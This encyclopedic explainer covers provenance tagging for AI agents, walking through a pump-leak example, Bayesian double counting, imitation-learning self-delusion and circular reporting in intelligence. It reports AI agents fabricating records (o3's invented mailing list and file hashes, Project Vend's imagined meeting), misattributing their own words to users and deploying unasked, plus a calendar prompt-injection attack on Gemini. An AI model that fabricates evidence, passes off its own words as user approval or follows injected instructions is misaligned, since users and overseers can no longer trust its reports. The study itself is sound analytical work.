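# Provenance tagging for AI agents: telling data from the world apart from the agent's own writes

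## Agents that read what they wrote

Provenance tagging means labeling stored information with who or what produced it, when, and from what earlier material. The labels matter for AI agents because an agent that keeps notes will later read them back, and a line it wrote itself looks much like one that came from a person or an instrument. An agent that cannot tell the two apart may mistake its own earlier conclusion for new evidence and become more confident without having learned anything. The tags are meant to help it decide how much to discount its own writing.

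An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts through tools over many steps, for example by searching the web, running code or reading instruments. A store is any place the agent writes to and later reads from, such as a memory database, a notes file, a ticket system or a document it shares with people. Each item in a store is a record. A record is world-originated if something other than the agent produced it, such as a sensor, a person or an outside document. Self-authored records are those written by the agent or by another instance of the same agent, such as yesterday's session. A provenance tag is the data on a record that gives its source and how it came about.

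### Why agents write things down

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks outgrow it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which the company's model Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, the agent needed note-keeping tools because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the window. Coding agents have the same problem between sessions. The VentureBeat article *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

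Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes a folder of files that Claude can create, read, edit and delete, and that persists between sessions. Turning the tool on adds instructions to the model's prompt to check the memory folder before doing anything else, record progress as it works, and assume that its context window might reset at any moment. For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends a progress log and a feature checklist, which each new session reads first. The session can then recover the state of the project in seconds without exploring the code again. The weakness is that it relies on what an earlier session wrote about the code. Anthropic seems to recognize this risk, since it advises counting a feature as complete only after an end-to-end test confirms that it works.

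Agents also shorten what they keep through consolidation, the often automatic rewriting of raw history into stored facts, lessons or summaries. Anthropic's version, called compaction, summarises the whole conversation when it nears the limit of the context window. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Google Gemini team's technical report on that model family, describes a more layered arrangement. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue on a live stream. Zhang's software replaced the agent's list of past actions with a summary every 100 turns, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the existing summaries again. After that, the agent's record of its early moves was largely a summary of summaries.

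### A leak at pump 3

Suppose an agent maintains the pumps in a plant and uses a leak sensor that is right 80% of the time. On Monday the sensor signals a leak at pump 3, and the agent writes the note "pump 3 leaks". On Tuesday it summarizes its notes and includes the leak. On Wednesday it reads the summary and files a repair ticket in the plant's maintenance system. On Thursday it starts a new session with the list of open tickets. Staff file most tickets, so the agent reads this one as if a person had seen the leak and reported it.

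The sensor's signal, the note, the summary and the ticket now all mention a leak, but only the signal is an observation. No person or machine has checked the pump since Monday.

A record's lineage is the chain of records and steps that produced it, and a root observation is an item from the world at the start of a lineage. The note, the summary and the ticket share a single root observation, Monday's signal. An agent that treats two of them as independent evidence is double counting. On Thursday it might find the summary in its notes and the ticket in the maintenance system, conclude that the staff agree with its own records, and shut the pump down.

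Each step in the story was sensible. An agent should note a warning, keep its notes short and ask for repairs. The records could all be true, since pump 3 may well be leaking. The agent's mistake is to overestimate the evidence for the leak. A human technician would probably remember filing the ticket. The agent has no memory of it in Thursday's session, so it can recognise the ticket as its own only if the ticket or a log kept with it identifies the author.

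### Where a record can come from

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, lists what can lead an agent to write to its memory: user input, retrieved documents, observations of the environment, tool outputs, feedback, the agent's own reflections and messages from other agents. It recommends that a memory distinguish between raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories. For the narrower task of judging what a record is worth as evidence, it helps to separate seven origins, including one missing from the survey's list, a state of the world that the agent itself brought about.

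| Origin | At the plant | Does it add information about the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | The sensor's signal, stored unaltered | Yes |
| Tool output | The result of a query to the plant's pressure log | Yes, unless the tool returns the agent's own writing |
| User statement | An engineer types that pump 3 is dripping | Yes, if the engineer looked and is not repeating the ticket |
| The agent's inference | The agent concludes that a seal has failed | No; it interprets what was already there |
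| The agent's summary | Tuesday's summary | No |
| Another agent's copy | A scheduling agent copies the leak into its own plan | No |
| A state the agent changed | The agent closes a valve, then reads zero flow | Only about the effect of closing the valve |

The valve is a difficult case for provenance tags. The flow meter works, the reading is new, and a tag listing the meter as the source would be accurate. But an agent that has forgotten it closed the valve could mistake zero flow for a sign that pump 3 is failing.

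Copies and changed states both appeared in the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest. The project gives several agents a shared goal, memory files, their own virtual computers and a group chat, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. While four of the agents were organising a public event, one of them, running on OpenAI's model o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that when o3 told a second agent, Sonnet, to look the list up, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file with a matching name. The agents recorded the list in their memories and searched for it for four days, although several people told them it had never existed. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, o3 even gave SHA-256 hashes (digital fingerprints computed from a file's contents)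 for files that did not exist. A third agent, Opus, tried to produce the file described in the agents' notes by rebuilding it from its mailbox. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that the result was a list of the agents themselves and the helpdesk.

The 93-person list also had no root observation. Other memory stores contain similar records. In Project Vend, the shopkeeping agent presented itself as a human for a time, and its notes from that period describe a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. The agent then told puzzled employees what had been said in the imaginary meeting to explain its behaviour.

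### Three documented cases

The Pokémon agent is the best-known example, partly because an audience watched it play. It finished the game after 813 hours, but spent many of them on impossible tasks. In Pokémon Blue, for example, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which the original does not contain. The agent spent many hours trying to find the Tea or hand it over.

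The Gemini team uses the term "context poisoning" for an especially bad form of such fixation. Misinformation about the state of the game gets into many parts of the agent's context, including the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. The context also held a map, which Zhang's software filled in from the game's own memory as the agent explored, but these true records from the world were not enough to correct the agent's mistaken ones. A reviewer was not enough either. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same poisoned context, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations. The Gemini team names this reviewer as one of the causes of the fixations.

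This evidence is anecdotal. The Gemini team calls fixations "not an uncommon occurrence" but gives no count. The idea of the Tea must have come from the model's training, since the Tea exists only in the remakes, and the agent's own records then made the idea persist. In a second run, an instruction to play as a complete newcomer seems to have prevented several similar errors from training.

*Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact* describes a smaller case and includes the database rows. On 17 April 2026 a software developer, חן, asked a personal agent about Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model that had been public knowledge for about ten days. The local model that normally answered was timing out, so the question went to another Anthropic model, Sonnet, which replied that Mythos was folklore. A summarising step then extracted claims from the conversation and stored them in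 the category "fact". Three of the rows stated the same denial in different words. Four days later, in a fresh session, the agent gave the same false answer and, when חן challenged it, listed the stored rows.

The rows did have a source column, which read "summary". That was accurate, but it recorded only the last step and didn't show that a model had made the claim and nobody had checked it. חן had planned a verification step, but it depended on the local model and failed along with it. Sonnet had no knowledge of Mythos and might well have repeated the denial with an empty memory, so the case is stronger evidence that an unverified claim became a stored fact than that the stored fact caused the second answer.

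The third case concerns authority, meaning what a record's source permits an agent to do with it, including acting on it. Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes a group of software agents that save files in a shared document space for later agents to read. Ward saw one of them reason that "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Phil is Ward himself, who had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The line came from a document in the shared space, and the agent could not tell who had put it there. Ward concludes that an earlier agent did. He reports that this has happened a few times, and that he caught it only because he happened to be reading. He argues that an agent may question an outdated or doubtful entry but defers to one that carries a human's name. The account is one man's recollection, without logs, but the mechanism he proposes is ordinary.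 Agents describe joint work in phrases such as "we decided" and "you approved", and then save those phrases in the file.

Something similar can happen without a separate store. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects examples of a coding agent mistaking its own messages for the user's. Dwyer's *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* describes one in which the agent found five typos in a draft article, wrote to itself that they were intentional and that it should deploy, published the draft, and told Dwyer that he had written the message. Young reports that the same agent, left alone to monitor training runs, wrote itself messages that began with "Human:" and obeyed them. Dwyer first blamed the harness, the program that runs the model and labels each message with its author, but later reports from people using other interfaces and models have made that explanation less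 certain.

### Poisoned records and stale ones

Security researchers use "poisoning" differently, to mean an attack. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), attackers put instructions in the title of a meeting invitation sent to the victim's Google Calendar. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetched the title, and the instructions led Gemini to produce spam, phishing messages and toxic content. The researchers call this "short-term context poisoning", nearly the same phrase the Gemini team uses for an agent that misled itself. The symptoms can look alike too. חן first took the agent offline, believing that somebody had compromised it.

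Defences against attack will not necessarily help with self-authored errors. A filter for hostile text from strangers is not designed to stop the maintenance agent's note about pump 3, which is honest, looks harmless and was written by the agent itself. The two problems can also occur together. Once an agent has summarised a planted instruction, the summary is self-authored, and only someone who can trace its lineage can see its hostile origin.

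Staleness is a separate problem. If a technician replaces the seal on Tuesday night, Monday's note was true when the agent wrote it but is now out of date. To address this, Wang and colleagues want each memory to include the date it was created or last updated, the evidence behind it, and whether that evidence still holds or later observations have replaced it. Dates do little to prevent double counting, because the leak may still be there on Thursday and the agent would still be counting one observation as two. Copying can even make dates misleading, since Wednesday's ticket looks two days newer than the signal it is based on. Deleting old files doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic suggests that developers consider deleting memory files that have not been accessed for a long time, but this rule would never remove a false note that the agent reads every morning.

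## What an agent's own record is worth as evidence

By Thursday, four items mention a leak at pump 3: the sensor's signal, the agent's note, its summary and the ticket. Under simple assumptions, probability theory gives the exact probability the agent should assign to the leak. That probability depends on what the agent knew when it wrote each item.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes's theorem connects the two:

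odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose the sensor that signaled a leak in pump 3 on Monday is 80% accurate whether or not the pump leaks. The probability of that signal is then 0.8 if the pump leaks and 0.2 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a leak was as likely as not beforehand, the signal raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, so the agent should be 80% confident that the pump leaks.

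Further observations multiply the odds again only if they are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

### Why the note adds nothing to the signal

Suppose the agent wrote its note, M, from the signal alone. Whether the pump really leaks then affects the note only through the signal. Given the signal, the note is equally probable with and without a leak:

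P(M | E, H) = P(M | E, not H) = P(M | E)

Bayes's theorem for an agent that already has the signal is

P(H | E, M) = P(H | E) × P(M | E, H) / P(M | E)

The last two terms are equal and cancel, which leaves

P(H | E, M) = P(H | E)

The note has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent should stay at 80%. The same holds for the summary and the ticket, however carefully the agent worded them. An agent that treats all four items as independent multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 to get odds of 256 to 1, or 99.6% confidence. It would expect to be wrong in about one of 257 such cases but would be wrong in one of five.

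Philosophers describe this relation by saying that the signal "screens off" the note. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson, 2009) gives the example of a detective who looks for a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints matter because they show that the suspect was there, so they add nothing if the detective already knows that.

Weatherson's main question is close to the agent's. A thinker makes a judgment from some evidence and knows that she has made it. Other people could reasonably treat her judgment as evidence, but if she counts it alongside the evidence behind it, she seems to be double counting. She could avoid this by letting the evidence screen off the judgment, as in the derivation above, or by letting the judgment screen off the evidence. Weatherson argues that the view that judgments screen evidence is false, although several popular theories in epistemology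 depend on it. At the plant, that view would leave two agents that disagreed about a sensor log unable to settle the matter by going back to the log, because each would have replaced it with its own verdict.

The derivation holds only if the note came from the signal alone. Suppose that on Monday the agent also checked a second, independent sensor, equally reliable, and wrote the note only because both gave a signal. It stored the first signal but not the second. On Thursday the note adds evidence to the stored signal because it implies that the second sensor also gave one, so the odds should be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The same note, "pump 3 leaks", can therefore multiply the odds by 1 or by 4, and the agent can tell which only if it knows what the note was based on.

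Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, use a theorem called the data-processing inequality to argue that information about the world enters through the primary data, and that each later step, such as a summary or a figure, can only preserve it or lose some of it. The exception is when a later step adds information from another source. If an engineer who has heard the pump dripping corrects the summary, the summary becomes better evidence than the signal it was based on.

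### What the note is worth once the signal is gone

Often the agent no longer has the signal, because its context has been reset or the plant has deleted old logs. The note is then evidence about the signal, and through it about the pump. Suppose transcription is 95% faithful: the agent writes "pump 3 leaks" after 95% of signals and, by mistake, on 5% of days without one. Then

P(M | H) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

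P(M | not H) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

The note's likelihood ratio is 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35, and an agent that has only the note should be 77% confident. As evidence, the note is a slightly weaker substitute for the signal. If the signal later turns up in an archive, the agent should go back to 4 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios would count the same reading twice and give 13.4 to 1, or 93%.

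If the summary and the ticket are each 95% faithful copies of the item before, the evidence weakens with every step.

| The only item the agent has | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 4 | 80% |
| Note | 3.35 | 77% |
| Summary | 2.89 | 74% |
| Ticket | 2.55 | 72% |

Several copies can be better than one if the agent made them separately. If it wrote two notes directly from the signal, with independent slips, and they agree, their joint ratio is 3.96, because it is unlikely that both misrecord the signal. More such notes bring the ratio closer to 4 but never above it, because their agreement makes it more certain that the sensor gave the signal but doesn't make the sensor less likely to be wrong.

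Invented notes weaken a record more than missing ones do. If the agent fails to record 20% of signals but invents a note on 5% of quiet days, the note's ratio falls from 3.35 to 3.25. If it records 95% of signals but invents a note on 20% of quiet days, the ratio falls to 2.29. Evidence "lives in the denominator", as Kamitani and Shirakawa put it, so the strength of a record depends mainly on how often the agent would have written it even without a signal.

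### Records that are partly independent

Most stores hold records that are neither plain copies nor fully independent. Two sensors may share a power supply, and two summaries may draw on some of the same notes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of any two records have a correlation of r, then n records are worth

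n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Four records with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6. Adding records helps less and less, since the total can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two records, and even with 0.1 it is ten.

Kamitani and Shirakawa assume that every record estimates the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size and the same correlation between each pair. Extending their result from precision to likelihood ratios also requires normally distributed errors with a known correlation, and even then it holds only on average. A leak is a yes-or-no question, so the formula is only a rough guide for the pump. Using it, we raise 4 to the power 1.6, which gives odds of about 9.2 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

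The true figure can be quite different. Suppose that in half of all cases the four records are copies of one reading, and in the other half they come from four separate readings, and the agent can't tell which. The correlation is again 0.5. If all four records indicate a leak, the likelihood ratio is exactly 6, which gives an 86% probability of a leak. An agent that could read each record's lineage would do better than one that applied an average discount for dependence, because it would know whether the odds were 4 to 1 or 256 to 1.

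Knowing that the records have a common origin is also not enough. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) models such records as separate, noisy versions of one unknown signal and finds that they could have any pattern of correlation. Sensor networks face the same problem and use fusion algorithms designed for unknown correlations.

### Deriving the conclusion again

An agent that doubts its note might reread the sensor log and work out the answer again. This helps only because real agents sometimes misread logs. Suppose this one reads the log correctly 90% of the time. If it finds a signal on the first reading, it should be 74% confident of a leak. If a second reading with independent errors agrees, its confidence should rise to 79.3%. Further readings that agree bring it closer to 80% but never past it, because they check the agent's reading of the log and add no new evidence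 from the pump.

The second reading helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of those in the first. If the agent makes the same mistake every time it reads the log, its confidence should stay at 74% no matter how often it rereads it.

Language models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models would never raise that above about 2.6. The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, and the actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method without that assumption gave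 almost the same result, 2.16. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

The people in Kohli's main test often disagreed with each other, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that most of those people rejected. Still, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent models on the other tasks too, including one where its majority vote was right 89% of the time.

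An agent that checks its own work usually uses the same model again, which is probably a weaker check than using a different model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two AI judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Two sessions of one agent don't differ even in that seed. If the second session also has the first one's conclusion in its context, its errors are likely to be even less independent, as with the reviewer in the Pokémon run, which read the same poisoned context as the player.

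Repeating a test can make the stored result less informative if the agent keeps only the result it was looking for. If a diagnostic test detects 80% of leaks and gives a false alarm for 5% of sound pumps, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the agent runs the test five times, with independent errors, and stores "positive" when any run is positive, the chance of a false alarm on a sound pump rises to 23% and the likelihood ratio of the stored result falls to 4.4. Kamitani and Shirakawa want researchers to keep an auditable record of every analysis they ran, and an agent's notes need the same information.

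### Choosing is different from observing

Agents also record their actions, and these records can mislead in another way. Suppose an agent's model learned from the plant's old logs that technicians isolate a pump when they have found it leaking. In those logs, an isolated pump is good evidence of a leak. The agent now isolates pump 3 on a guess that it is leaking. When it later reads "pump 3 isolated", it would conclude from the pattern it learned that the pump was leaking, which it had only guessed before.

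*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without access to what the expert knew, learns that whichever box is opened holds the prize. This rule works very well for predicting the expert, but when the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random and applies the rule to its own choice. It then assigns 100% probability to having found the prize, although the correct probability is still 50%.

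Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the choice and o for what the agent then observes. The deluded update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

and the correct one is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a), a notation from the study of causation, marks a as something the agent itself set. At every step, the correct update keeps the observation factor and drops the action factor, P(a | θ), which describes an expert who knew more than the agent. Screening off is again the reason to drop it. The agent chose on the basis of what it already knew, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the prize.

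Both factors matter in a less extreme version, where the expert opens the right box 90% of the time. The agent picks box 1 at random and hears a croak before lifting the lid. The chance of a croak is 0.8 if the frog is in that box and 0.2 if it isn't.

| Update | Prior odds of a prize in box 1 | Factor for the choice | Factor for the croak | Probability of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | 1 | 9 | 1/4 | 69% |
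| Correct | 1 | dropped | 1/4 | 20% |

The deluded agent hears a frog and still expects a prize.

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can become more confident in a wrong choice over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, so each time a deluded agent plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any one rival, by 6. A round without a payout should cut those odds to a third, so playing and losing still doubles them. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the deluded agent settled mainly on a wrong machine. With the correct update, the agent ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic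 explains why the deluded agent gets stuck.

An agent should still take its own actions into account. As with the closed valve, an action is evidence about its effects but not about the state of the world beforehand, and the agent needs to know what causes what to tell the two apart. The delusion matters less when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. For example, an agent with a clear camera view of pump 3 would soon correct itself.

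Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word written by a language model and the same word written by a user as entirely different symbols. This is an early theoretical argument for marking authorship in a model's input. They suggest a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system so that people don't mistake their own movements for outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. As a remedy in training, they propose letting the model act and then having an expert show what the expert would have done at that point. This requires an expert to be available during training, and they considered it an open problem to do the same from recordings alone.

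Later work supports the diagnosis and clarifies when the delusion occurs. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied a similar game with five options. With some settings, a model trained only on recordings of the expert kept repeating its first random choice, and was right only one time in five even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. Small changes in how often the expert or the feedback was wrong could turn success into failure. The slot-machine example suggests why. Confidence in a wrong choice grows if the factor for repeating a choice outweighs the average effect of bad feedback, but if that factor falls even slightly short, confidence shrinks and the agent recovers.

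Swamy and colleagues' remedy is on-policy training, in which the model learns from situations its own actions created. In their game, a model trained this way matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. In simulated control tasks, models trained only on recordings did worse when they could see the history of the task than when they couldn't.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) treats the problem as less serious. It gives a formal measure of the delusion and notes that further training on the right data removes it. A developer can teach a model the structure of a task from plentiful recordings, then correct the delusion with little further training. For an agent with a store, the correction would depend on what that further training covers. A model might learn to handle its own actions within a session and still be misled by a ticket it filed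 the day before, if its training never included such a case.

### Trusting a past self

An obvious objection to discounting the agent's own writing is that the agent may have seen far more when it wrote a note than it can see now, including logs and messages that no longer exist. People rely on conclusions whose grounds they have forgotten, which seems reasonable. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz, 2025) discusses someone who learns from a biologist that frogs have three livers and years later remembers only the claim. One defence of this belief is that it is itself evidence, because a person who usually forms such beliefs for good reasons probably had a good reason for this one.

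The objection is right about lost evidence, since the likelihood ratio of 3.35 for a note without its signal makes the same allowance. But an agent that ignored its notes altogether would also lose money, as a betting argument from Schwarz shows when applied to the pump. On Monday, the agent is 80% confident that pump 3 leaks and pays 80 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it does. By Thursday the signal is gone. If the agent disregards its note, it returns to 50% confidence and will sell the bet for 50 cents, losing 30 cents whether or not the pump leaks. An agent that gives the note its proper weight would not sell for less than 77 cents.

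How much to trust the note is a separate question. Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* distinguishes remembering a conclusion from reading it in a diary. A detective who remembers who committed a murder still holds the belief for his original reasons, even if he can't recall the clues at that moment. If years later he has forgotten the case and finds the name in his old diary, he is in the same position as someone hearing it from another person. Whether he should believe it depends on his present grounds for thinking the diary reliable. A new session that reads a notes file looks much more like the detective with his diary. Even if the file is part of the agent's mind, the session can find in it only what an earlier session wrote down.

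Barnett also imagines a diary with two entries, where the writer had good reasons for only one. A reader who sees just the conclusions has no basis for believing one and doubting the other. An agent is in the same position when its store contains both "pump 3 leaks", from a sensor, and a claim that an earlier session made up. A tag identifying the evidence behind each record would give the agent a reason to treat them differently.

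Schwarz goes further and argues that an agent should sometimes keep a belief that its present evidence no longer supports. In one of his cases, a treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest. You look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, someone replaces that memory overnight with a memory of an empty chest. On Wednesday you will remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is, so the memories have a likelihood ratio of 1 and seem to leave the probability for each chest at one in three. Schwarz holds that you should still believe what you saw, so if the treasure was in the red chest, you should still be confident of that on Wednesday.

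Schwarz admits to some unease about this verdict, since nobody could build an agent that reliably followed it. The agent would need different beliefs in situations it cannot tell apart. He replies that a rule of rationality need not be what he calls a construction manual for ideal agents, but a developer does need one. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* treats beliefs inherited from a past self as "just another source of information", and holds that someone whose memory has been disrupted should take the disruption into account like any other fact. An agent can follow this rule. If the maintenance agent would have found "pump 3 leaks" in its notes whatever the sensor did on Monday, it should not change its mind at all because of the note.

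## Circular reporting, and how sensor networks avoid counting a message twice

People counted evidence twice long before AI agents kept notes. A claim can return to the person who first made it, or reach a reader by several routes, and look like confirmation each time. Intelligence officers and journalists call this circular reporting. Engineers found the same problem in sensor networks, where they could measure it, and devised several remedies, each with drawbacks.

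### The Niger uranium forgeries

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush cited the British government for the claim that Saddam Hussein had "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". A more specific story, that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq, had been circulating inside the US government for over a year. American officials received it through several channels, but much of the reporting was based on one set of forged documents.

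The US Senate's intelligence committee traced the story in a July 2004 report. On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a foreign intelligence service's report that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Press reports widely identified the service as Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The claim was somewhat plausible because Iraq had obtained uranium ore from Niger in the late 1970s, as the British government's Butler Review records in a part reproduced in *Niger Uranium, Some Background III* (2005). But the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the report highly suspect because a French consortium controlled Niger's uranium industry, and the CIA told its readers that no other source corroborated it.

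The same service supplied a second report in February 2002 and a third in March. The second contained the supposed verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons a year, and this detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. But the detail came from the same source as the first report, so it did not confirm the story, and the CIA did not know how the service had obtained its information. Within a week of the second report, the Defense Intelligence Agency had written its own paper on the sale without assessing the credibility of the reporting. In October 2002 the US agencies wrote in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". Yellowcake is the concentrate that mills extract from the ore. The passage on Niger rested mainly on the same three reports.

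The documents themselves surfaced on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave copies to the US embassy in Rome. A State Department analyst was suspicious almost at once, because a companion paper with a matching stamp described Iraq and Iran both taking part in a military campaign against the major world powers, which he found completely implausible. CIA analysts did not ask for copies until January 2003. They believed the foreign service had already sent them the text word for word, so the documents would add nothing new.

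They were right that a second copy of a text is no further evidence that the text is true. But the documents also had letterheads, signatures and stamps, which a transcript leaves out, and these revealed the forgery. The International Atomic Energy Agency received copies in early February and had concluded by 3 March that they were fakes. Going back to an original can therefore be worthwhile even for a reader who has a perfect transcript.

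In November 2002 France seemed to offer separate confirmation when a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. France's opposition to the war may have made its agreement look especially independent. According to the Senate report, the US government learned on 4 March 2003 that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents. Talking Points Memo cited this as a sign that many of the apparently separate reports were "the fruit of the same poison tree". The Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* instead reports that the French found little reason to believe the story. The two accounts may concern different officials or different dates.

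By early 2003 an American official could have pointed to seven apparent sources.

| Apparent source | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| Three CIA reports, October 2001 to March 2002 | One foreign service, whose information came from the forgeries |
| Defense Intelligence Agency paper, February 2002 | The second CIA report |
| National Intelligence Estimate, October 2002 | For Niger, mainly the three CIA reports |
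| Documents from Rome, October 2002 | The forgeries themselves |
| French assessment, November 2002 | At first, the same documents |
| A former US ambassador's trip to Niger, February 2002 | A former prime minister's account of a meeting in 1999 |
| British white paper, September 2002 | Other intelligence, according to the Butler Review |

The last two rows show that not everything was circular. The ambassador, Joseph Wilson, told US officials that there was nothing to the story, but he also reported that a former prime minister of Niger had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and thought it wanted uranium. The Senate committee's *Niger Conclusions* record that most analysts found the original story more credible after reading this, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts. PBS reported in July 2004 that the Butler Review had backed the British claim and concluded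 that it did not depend on the forgeries. Bush's sentence, which cited Britain, may therefore have had better support than the story of a sale.

One way to test a claim like this is to remove the suspect source and check whether the remaining evidence still supports it. The CIA did this in June 2003 and told its director in a memorandum that, without the false documents, it no longer had enough reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. It did not distribute the memorandum outside the agency. It had recalled the three original reports in April, but by the time of the Senate report the intelligence agencies had still not published a correction to the National Intelligence Estimate. A truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it, would at least have listed which later papers depended on the recalled reports.

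Doubts, like corrections, were easily lost. The State Department's bureau had called the uranium claims "highly dubious" in its contribution to the National Intelligence Estimate, but staff reformatting the text accidentally moved this dissent into an annex on aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the passage it disputed.

The Senate committee also described a related fault called "layering", in which analysts build a new judgment mainly on earlier judgments, without much new reporting. For example, the agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons largely because they had assessed that it might be moving such weapons around, and they based that assessment largely on the presence of a particular tanker truck. The committee accepted that such reasoning can be useful, but objected that analysts had not told readers about the uncertainty at each level. If each of three steps is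 80% likely to be right given the one before it, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

### The minister's extra name

Circular reporting can also happen in public within days. On 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was appointed Germany's economy minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the ten given names in his Wikipedia entry. The tabloid Bild printed the longer name on its front page the next day, and Spiegel Online, a leading news site, repeated it, according to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*. Spiegel Online had received the correct name from the news agency DPA, but its writer had checked only Wikipedia. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* lists several more German outlets that made the same mistake.

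According to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009), somebody then removed the error from the entry, and somebody else put it back, citing one of the press stories that had repeated it. An editor who counted Bild, Spiegel Online and the other outlets as separate sources would have thought the name well supported, though one person had made it up.

Comparing dates would have exposed this loop, since a newspaper story cannot be the source of a claim that was on Wikipedia before the story was published. But a later date only suggests that a story copied Wikipedia. If the name had been genuine, a reporter who asked the minister for it would also have published after the edit.

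A circular claim can be harder to correct once a reputable source repeats it. In 2009 someone put the wrong release year for a Casio watch, 1991, on Wikipedia, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed the right year, 1989, but the BBC usually counts as reliable, and Wikipedia did not restore the right year until another broadcaster reported on the mistake in 2019. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this kind of loop "citogenesis".

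### What US intelligence rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets rules for how American intelligence analysts cite sources in Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote identifies the document, its originator and its date, and should refer to "the most original source" that has the information in usable form. Analysts also describe the quality of a source, including its access, its motives and how current its information is. If they substantially change a description that came with the source, they must note the change and explain why. Agencies must keep a record of any source that might disappear, such as a web page or a chat session, normally for at least a year.

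These are good rules for an agent's notes too. In the plant, an agent that followed them would support its claim about pump 3 with Monday's sensor signal, not the repair ticket.

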